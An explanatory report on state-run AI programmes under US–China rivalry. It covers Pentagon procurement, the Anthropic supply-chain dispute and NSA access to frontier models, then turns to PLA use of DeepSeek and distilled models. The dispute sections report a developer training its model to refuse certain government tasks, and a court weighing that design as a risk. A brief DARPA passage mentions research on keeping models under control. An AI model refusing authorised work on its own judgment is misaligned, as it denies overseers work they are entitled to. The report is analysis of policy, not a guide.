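# Government-internal AI development under great-power competition

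## What is a government-internal AI programme?

Government-internal AI development is work on artificial intelligence that a state agency itself controls, rather than work that a company does and then sells to the state. These agencies are mostly armed forces and intelligence services. The most important systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies build nearly all of them. Governments in the United States, China and several other countries buy access to these models, copy them onto secret networks, retrain them and occasionally build their own. Officials often justify this work by pointing to a rival doing the same.

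### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions are determined by numbers called weights, and a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are too.

Pre-training makes them useful. Software cuts an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. It then compares the guess with the real token and nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the guess better. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help it to predict. The work takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and engineers estimate the amount with a rule of thumb:

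operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at roughly six operations per weight per token. Ten thousand AI chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need roughly 18 days. Frontier models take far more computation, so anyone who wants to train one needs chips, buildings and electricity on an industrial scale.

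After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model, adjusting its weights further by training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers to questions or tasks that a grader can score. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on medical notes, and an intelligence agency could fine-tune one on intercepted messages. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what pre-training does.

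To run the finished model, the operator loads its weights onto chips. When a user sends a question, the chips compute the answer token by token, using about two operations per weight for each token, without changing the weights. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights in the example take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training takes thousands of chips weeks, but someone can copy the resulting file in an afternoon, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

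### Five degrees of state involvement

In the lightest form of programme, an agency uses a company's service. The company keeps the model weights, and agency staff type questions into a chat window. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce whose first tool was Google's Gemini for Government, as Perez reported in *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*.

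An agency can also have a company's model hosted on a government network. Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems in late 2024, hosted by the defence contractor Palantir, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Eight other companies agreed to similar deployments in May 2026. In these arrangements, the company has still done all the training, and its contract still governs what the agency may do with the model.

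Fine-tuning on government data goes further, because the agency ends up with a model that nobody else has. Journalists reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. That counts as fine-tuning if the unit started from somebody else's weights, and as something more ambitious if it did not.

Some state bodies train a model from scratch. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, did so with its Falcon language models and published the weights in 2023. A state can therefore control a model's training without keeping the model secret.

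In the most centralised kind of programme, a state directs all of its country's frontier development. The United States did this for the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. No government is publicly known to have done it for AI, though several writers have proposed it. Among American programmes, the Genesis Mission of November 2025 comes closest in the language used to describe it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the mission describes orders for the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform. However, the department already owned those laboratories, and the companies that build frontier models remained under their own management.

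| What the state does | Who trains the model | Who controls the weights | Internal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a company's service | Company | Company | No |
| Hosts a company's model on its own network | Company | Company, by contract, unless the weights are public | Only if the agency runs public weights itself |
| Fine-tunes a model on its own data | Company, then agency | Agency, for the adapted copy | Yes |
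| Trains a model from the start | Agency | Agency | Yes |
| Directs the whole national effort | State | State | Yes |

The test in the last column is whether a state agency controls the weights, the training or both. This is hard to judge when an agency hosts a company's model. The Pentagon had physical access to a copy of Claude on a military server, but no right to retrain it or ignore Anthropic's terms. An agency needs no further permission to run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, on its own machines. The test can also be hard to apply to fine-tuning if a contractor does the work and keeps the result.

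The boundary matters first because it affects who controls the AI system. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and gave itself six months to remove the model. In June the president signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must now ensure that no outside entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American forces depend. A government that trained its own models would avoid the risk of a supplier doing this, but it would also have no supplier to object to how it used them, so any limits on use would have to come from law and its own rules.

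It is less clear whether buying or building is faster. A customer gets each new model soon after the company finishes it, without paying for failed attempts, but then has to approve it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. In the same article, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. An agency that builds its own models can design them for its approval process from the start, but it must find the chips and the people.

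Government-internal programmes and commercial ones differ more sharply in their secrecy. Companies have customers, investors and launch dates, and a rival's analysts can read about their models in the press. An agency with its own model need not announce it, so foreign governments have to guess what the model can do.

### Classified networks and Impact Levels

A classified network is a government computer network for secret material, physically separate from the public internet. The US government sorts such material into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for secret traffic and another service for top secret traffic.

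The Pentagon assigns an Impact Level to each cloud service it rents from a company. The level reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or cut off access to it. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out four levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that still needs protection, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. GenAI.mil opened at Level 5.

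At Level 6, the provider must dedicate an entire infrastructure to government work, separate from the one its other customers use, although DISA expects the equipment to be a close copy of the commercial version. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the result as a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. An AI model's weights must therefore be installed inside that environment, because users cannot send questions out of it. Some features of the public product also stop working. For example, a model on a sealed network cannot be linked to Google Search to reduce errors, as Gemini is on GenAI.mil.

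Level 7 is less clearly defined. The Pentagon used the term in May 2026, when it announced that the eight companies would deploy their models at Levels 6 and 7, but the DISA guide contains no such level and leaves everything above secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* likewise places top-secret data there. The German broadcaster DW reported that both levels stop at secret, but this is probably a mistake, because Level 6 already reaches secret and a higher level with the same limit would have little purpose.

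### Competition, races and the security dilemma

Great-power competition is the ongoing rivalry among the few states strong enough to shape world politics. Lynch (2026), in *Strategic Assessment 2025*, a volume from the US National Defense University, counts three: the United States, China and Russia. In his account, they mostly cooperated for more than two decades, drifted into rivalry at the end of the 2000s, and were preparing for possible armed conflict by the mid-2010s. In frontier AI, the competition is mainly between the United States and China.

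Race dynamics occur when each competitor's fear of falling behind changes how fast and how cautiously all of them proceed. American officials often describe AI development as a race. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said there is "no prize for second place" when he launched GenAI.mil. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order in the Federal Register that set up the mission, places America "in a race for global technology dominance". Such phrases are better evidence of how officials present their programmes than of why the programmes exist.

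In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. Suppose that state A trains a secret model to find weak points in its own power grid before an attacker does. The same model could find them in state B's grid. B's analysts see a new data centre, large chip orders and a hiring drive for people with security clearances, but not their purpose. They advise their government to assume the worst, and B starts its own programme. A discovers B's programme and takes it as proof that its first worry was justified. Both have spent heavily and are more exposed than before, though neither planned an attack.

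If B then skips three months of safety testing because it thinks A is ahead, the dilemma has also produced a race dynamic. The two can also occur separately. States that openly want supremacy will race even if they read each other's intentions perfectly. *Strategic Assessment 2025* holds in one passage that great powers do want supremacy, because dominating the international order offers more safety than most alternatives. Robert Jervis, who developed Herz's idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A general-purpose model fits the second condition rather well, since nobody can tell from its weights what its owner intends to do with it.

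### "Super intelligence" as an official name

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any model that exceeds human-level intelligence. Companies hope to build superintelligence in both senses.

The US government has used nearly the same words for something else since 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties the new term to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based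 systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. It includes even software that predicts when a truck engine will fail.

Trump explained the change by saying that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times attributed the change to AI's growing unpopularity with the American public. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording, so both terms are in use. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which could eventually give the two terms different meanings.

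American agencies now use "Super Intelligence" in official names without meaning a superhuman machine, and a reader who misses this change will misread much of what they have published since. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority", which a year earlier would have sounded like the announcement of a superhuman machine. The office's programmes continued as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is a task force of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Below, "superintelligence" as one word keeps its older meaning,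 and the two-word form appears only in official names and quotations.

### What outsiders can know

Public knowledge of these programmes comes from published documents, anonymous officials and inference, each of which has its own weakness.

Budgets are the most obvious gap. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request was the first with a separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. But MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* explains that this line also pays for drones, ground vehicles and vessels, and that only $200 million of it is specifically for AI and automation. Neither figure indicates the level of classified spending. The US government publishes yearly totals for its intelligence agencies but does not break them down by programme. Even publicly announced deals can lack a price. When the Pentagon named its eight suppliers, it did not disclose what, if anything,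 it was paying them, or when their models would be available.

Some public reporting on these programmes relies on unnamed sources. Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was "reportedly" using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. The report may well be right. People who disclose classified work risk prosecution, so their anonymity is not a reason to doubt them, but readers cannot check what they saw or whether they gain from telling it.

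Official statements have the opposite fault, because the officials who write them want to impress the world. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the press release on the eight companies, credits GenAI.mil with 1.3 million users in five months and with "cutting many tasks from months to days". Users can at least be counted, though the total does not show how often they came back. The release names no task and describes no measurement to support the claim about time saved. It also promises an "AI-first fighting force", but only weeks earlier Kahn had described the Claude deployment on classified networks as closer to a chatbot, which summarised information and had no connection to any weapon.

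## What do American agencies build, and what do they buy?

American defence and intelligence agencies buy nearly all of their advanced AI from companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the CDAO, called this a "commercial-first approach". The agencies themselves build mostly the software and data systems around a model. The policy came under strain within a year, when the Pentagon fell out with the only company whose model was running on its classified networks.

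### The rules on buying and building

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made buying the default for every agency that does national security work. Agencies must adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. If "security or mission limitations" rule out a commercial product, an agency may customise one, pay a company to do so, or develop its own technology. It must share the result with other agencies where possible.

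This exception is wide because the public text does not define the limitations, and an agency needs nobody's permission to start building under it. President Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, which could widen or narrow the exception without outsiders knowing.

Much of the memorandum is about dependence on suppliers. It gave the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change their purchasing so that the newest models from several vendors reach staff quickly. Agencies must enforce the ban on vendor off-switches and unapproved changes, through contract clauses or other means. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers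 within 30 days.

These rules protect an agency after it receives a model, but they give the agency no say in how the developer trains the model or which requests the developer trains the model to refuse.

Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), sees NSPM-11 as the government's attempt to manage a weak position. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he describes the United States as a large customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He argues that because the government cannot outbuild the companies, it uses contracts, penalties and competing suppliers to gain leverage over them. Nguyen led AI adoption across agencies, so his claim that the government cannot replicate the technology carries some weight, although he would not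 be free to describe a secret project if he knew of one. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced.

### What staff use, and the office that buys it

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform. It added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government at the start of September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. ChatGPT Mil keeps the department's data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data, Fortune (2026) reported. The department therefore gets a secure copy of a commercial product, and what its staff type does not make the model better at military work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said he wants to take the platform to higher classification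 levels, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

Stanley runs the Super Intelligence Office, formerly the CDAO. The Pentagon created the office in December 2021, and since August 2025 its head has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Its main programmes are the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders, and the War Data Platform. The office also gives military headquarters access to commercial models through an Army workspace, which runs on a product from the company Ask Sage.

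In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for the core integration work on the War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov. The work includes data operations, connecting tools, cybersecurity and a service desk. The order is about four times the ceiling of any of the 2025 contracts with model developers. The office mainly buys and integrates technology, and it pays contractors for much of the integration.

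### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic has since told a court that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, some months after the date Scientific American gives, under a government-specific usage policy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the dispute began in September 2025, when the Pentagon insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

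In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

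The contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small next to Anthropic's annual revenue of $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The designation hurt the company much more, because it also bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. The Pentagon also had something to lose, as an unnamed official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the other developers "are just behind" in specialised government applications.

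Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The department was punishing Anthropic for its public statements | Anthropic can influence how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |
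| Effect | Strikes down this designation | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the designation in March, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she went further and found that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could have cleared up if asked, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

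The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but applied a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic says it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear a design that kept Claude from work the department considered authorised and necessary.

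The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after installation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. That reasoning is hard to confine to one company, because every developer issues updates and decides during training what its model will refuse. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. If training alone gives a supplier too much influence, buying from several suppliers only partly solves the problem.

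Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation was still in force then.

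The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks failed. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the department was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but did not rule out other uses.

### Did the Pentagon start building its own models?

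The claim that the Pentagon responded by building its own language models comes from an interview Stanley gave to Bloomberg in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) opens by reporting that the department was working "to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools, which sounds like model-building. Stanley's own statement was more modest, saying that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*.

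Bringing a large language model (LLM) into an environment means installing it there. Stanley described the computers as government-owned, which leaves open who made the model. He added that engineering work on these LLMs had begun, which could refer to training them or to installing them on a sealed network.

The rest of the evidence suggests that the department was installing existing models. The Bloomberg report mentions efforts to "install" a different model, and eWeek names OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates. On the day the interview appeared, Michael told a conference that the department had "already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks" and that Google's Gemini would come next, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. Stanley was almost certainly describing the hosting of commercial models. His remarks do not rule out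 a separate in-house project, but they provide no evidence of one.

The two officials gave different impressions of how hard the change would be. Michael said he expected little disruption because the leading models were used in much the same way. Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in Iran. Both may have been right, since the Pentagon approves new software slowly.

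### Eight suppliers in place of one

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put the products of eight companies on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements are for "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

Michael presented the deals as insurance. At a Washington technology event the same month, he said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be so again, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He explained that putting a model on a classified system is much harder than running it on a public cloud, so the first company to manage it had no competition there.

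The eight agreements cover fewer than eight rival models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, meaning that they mainly supply the computers and cloud services on which models run. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had permission to operate on the classified networks or some were still seeking it, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, called the expansion "long overdue". She expected staff to learn the systems' weaknesses faster if they could compare several models' answers to the same question.

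Michael also said that the department had started working with open-source models. He did not name the suppliers, but Nvidia and the start-up Reflection are the most likely, since both work on open-weight models. If the department ran open-weight models on its own machines, it could remove refusals it does not want, and no supplier could withdraw the model. It would still have to accept the quality of the published model.

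### The NSA and early access to models

The NSA's leaders have disclosed an effort to obtain other developers' models, though the agency has the computers, secrecy and technical staff that might lead an outsider to suspect it of building a frontier model itself. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a joint task force in the spring of 2026 to work out how to run company models safely on the most highly classified networks. Rudd announced it in an internal email, and the public account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Politico, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. They said the trigger was a new kind of model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could find security holes faster than the best human hackers.

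Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, later told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name any company or say whether "access" meant using a company's online service, installing a copy on a government network, or receiving a model for security tests. His remark is only weak evidence that the NSA has no competitive model of its own, because an agency that had one would need other models less but would still want to test them.

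An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs security agencies to create classified tests of how well AI systems can hack, and the NSA's director decides whether a system is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order forbids turning it into a compulsory licence. The White House has told developers that the tests will not include open-weight models.

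If companies take part, the government will see some of the most capable models up to a month before those partners do. This modest head start does not give any agency the right to keep or retrain the weights. It was unclear from Kosiba's remarks whether any company had yet handed over a model.

The NSA was experimenting with Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, current and former officials told The New York Times. According to Defense One, the agency used the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. NSPM-11 allows such exceptions, but no public document shows which legal route the agency took.

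Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. NSPM-11's rule against vendor off-switches would not have prevented this, because the rule restrains companies and adversaries, and the interruption resulted from the government's own export policy. An agency with its own copy of the weights would have been better protected.

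### What agencies make for themselves

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the most likely source of a government model trained from scratch. The order that created it calls for scientific foundation models. These are large models that learn from scientific data, such as measurements and simulations, and that researchers can adapt to many problems. Such a model, trained on the department's own supercomputers, would be internal even if companies helped make it. NSPM-11 also directed the Energy Secretary to work with private and other partners to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions through Genesis. But scientific models, which might predict how an alloy will crack, are not general-purpose frontier models, and the department has announced no plan to train a frontier model on its own.

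DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pays for work that companies have little commercial reason to do. It developed a programme called AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, after consulting frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges about making models understandable to their operators, keeping the models under control and protecting them from deliberate attack. University teams will do the research, using models and computing power on the same scale as those of the frontier companies. The programme's manager, Matthew Marge, takes the division of labour for granted: "The frontier AI companies build and commercialize massive, high-capability models and compute." AI Forge could help the government better judge the models it buys, but it will not produce substitutes for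 them.

Several agencies have presented chatbots as their own. The CIA announced a ChatGPT-style tool for searching public information in 2023, without disclosing whose model it used. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT in 2024, and the Army had one called CamoGPT. Government staff built the interfaces and ran the services, but the language models used in NIPRGPT and CamoGPT appear to have been open-weight models from outside the government. These tools were internal in the sense that an agency controlled its copy of the weights, but they are not evidence that any agency can train a comparable model.

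Fine-tuning is the area most likely to grow. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

No public evidence shows an American agency pre-training a frontier language model. An agency is unlikely to have done so in secret, because suppliers, neighbours and budget committees would notice a training run of that size. Fine-tuning is much easier to hide, since a small cleared team could do it with published weights and a few racks of equipment. Agencies probably already have adapted models that they have not announced.

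## What are China and other states building inside government?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gets its general-purpose AI from companies, much as the Pentagon does. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has collected thousands of PLA purchasing documents.

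The terms of supply are different, though. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had kept control of Claude's weights, but a Chinese company that has published its weights has no such leverage over the PLA. A PLA unit that retrains those weights on a sealed network has an internal programme, even if it involves only a few engineers.

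### The PLA's own researchers

The PLA's best-known research bodies are the Academy of Military Sciences, its highest research institute, and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built the Tianhe supercomputers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the academy, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta, an American company, had paid for the pre-training, and the Chinese researchers added a small amount of specialist knowledge.

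Much of this work aims to produce small models that run on weapons or vehicles. Researchers at the academy ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated naval operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines, according to Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2026 Reuters investigation. NUDT researchers shrank an image model to fit on a drone, which could then navigate and analyse video after losing contact with its operator.

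The same investigation, which covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found a language model built for secret networks. Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, the unit's researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model meant to run entirely inside military networks. Training one model on another's output is known as distillation.

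State arms firms have similar plans. Recorded Future (2025) found that in December 2024 a research institute belonging to the state defence industry applied for a patent on a military language model trained on intercepted signals, reports from human agents, satellite imagery and public sources. The institute may not have built the model, since a patent application does not require it.

### State firms and private suppliers

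The Chinese government has tried for decades to get civilian technology into its armed forces. Its current policy for doing so, military-civil fusion, dates from 2007 and became central to defence planning under President Xi Jinping. The policy is also meant to make the old state arms firms compete for contracts. Officials have used the phrase less in public in recent years, but their aims seem unchanged.

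The best evidence on who supplies the PLA comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly to include drones, virtual-reality equipment and data collection. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, they looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

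| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

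Of the 338 firms, 243 reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned firms received over twice as much money. CSET's older study, *Harnessed Lightning*, also found that most of the 273 suppliers it identified were private companies founded after 2010. Military-civil fusion seems to have brought in many new suppliers without displacing the old ones, although McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy was the cause.

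"Private" is a loose label here, because the researchers relied on what each company disclosed about its owners. iFlytek Digital, for example, counts as private. The speech-recognition company iFlytek sold its stake in the firm in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries among the new owners were iFlytek executives, and iFlytek has links to the state's Academy of Sciences.

The sums are small. The 2,090 notices with a stated price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, while the four contracts the Pentagon signed with model developers in 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The number of awards rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study reports a rise of 16 per cent. The PLA does not publish its classified contracts, so these figures would not include a large secret purchase.

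### What the PLA asks for

Award notices name the winner but often contain little detail about the product, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese.

PLA units wanted software to find ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, predict political unrest from news and social media, and make or detect deepfakes. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Another wanted to scan the online activity of thousands of people, possibly the PLA's own staff. Many requests allowed only three to six months for delivery and offered little money, which suggests that units were trying out prototypes.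 Requests also often required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which conflicts with the PLA's search for new companies and would have excluded DeepSeek, founded in 2023, at the time.

Tools that help commanders make decisions came up repeatedly. Probasco and colleagues link this to the PLA's low opinion of its own officers' judgement. However, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim found that the number of articles in the PLA's newspaper affirming that the commander makes the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to УНІАН's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, which summarises his article in War on the Rocks. Lim adds that political purges give officers a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. A decision-support model given such reports would repeat the exaggeration and make it seem more authoritative.

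A procurement request shows what a unit wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered it or anyone used it. Other researchers can't easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. The PLA publishes these requests partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, so they probably over-represent small commercial jobs. They also leave out free downloads, because a unit that installs an open-weight model on computers it already owns has nothing to buy.

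### DeepSeek and Qwen on military networks

The PLA's interest in language models centres on DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of documents in six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, using a larger collection, in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters could not verify all of their tenders. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that appear on the PLA's purchasing site each day.

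Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company cleared for classified work that builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips. The tasks vary widely. McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. A unit in Anhui Province had earlier sought a cyber training range that connected to DeepSeek and could carry out an "intelligent attack".

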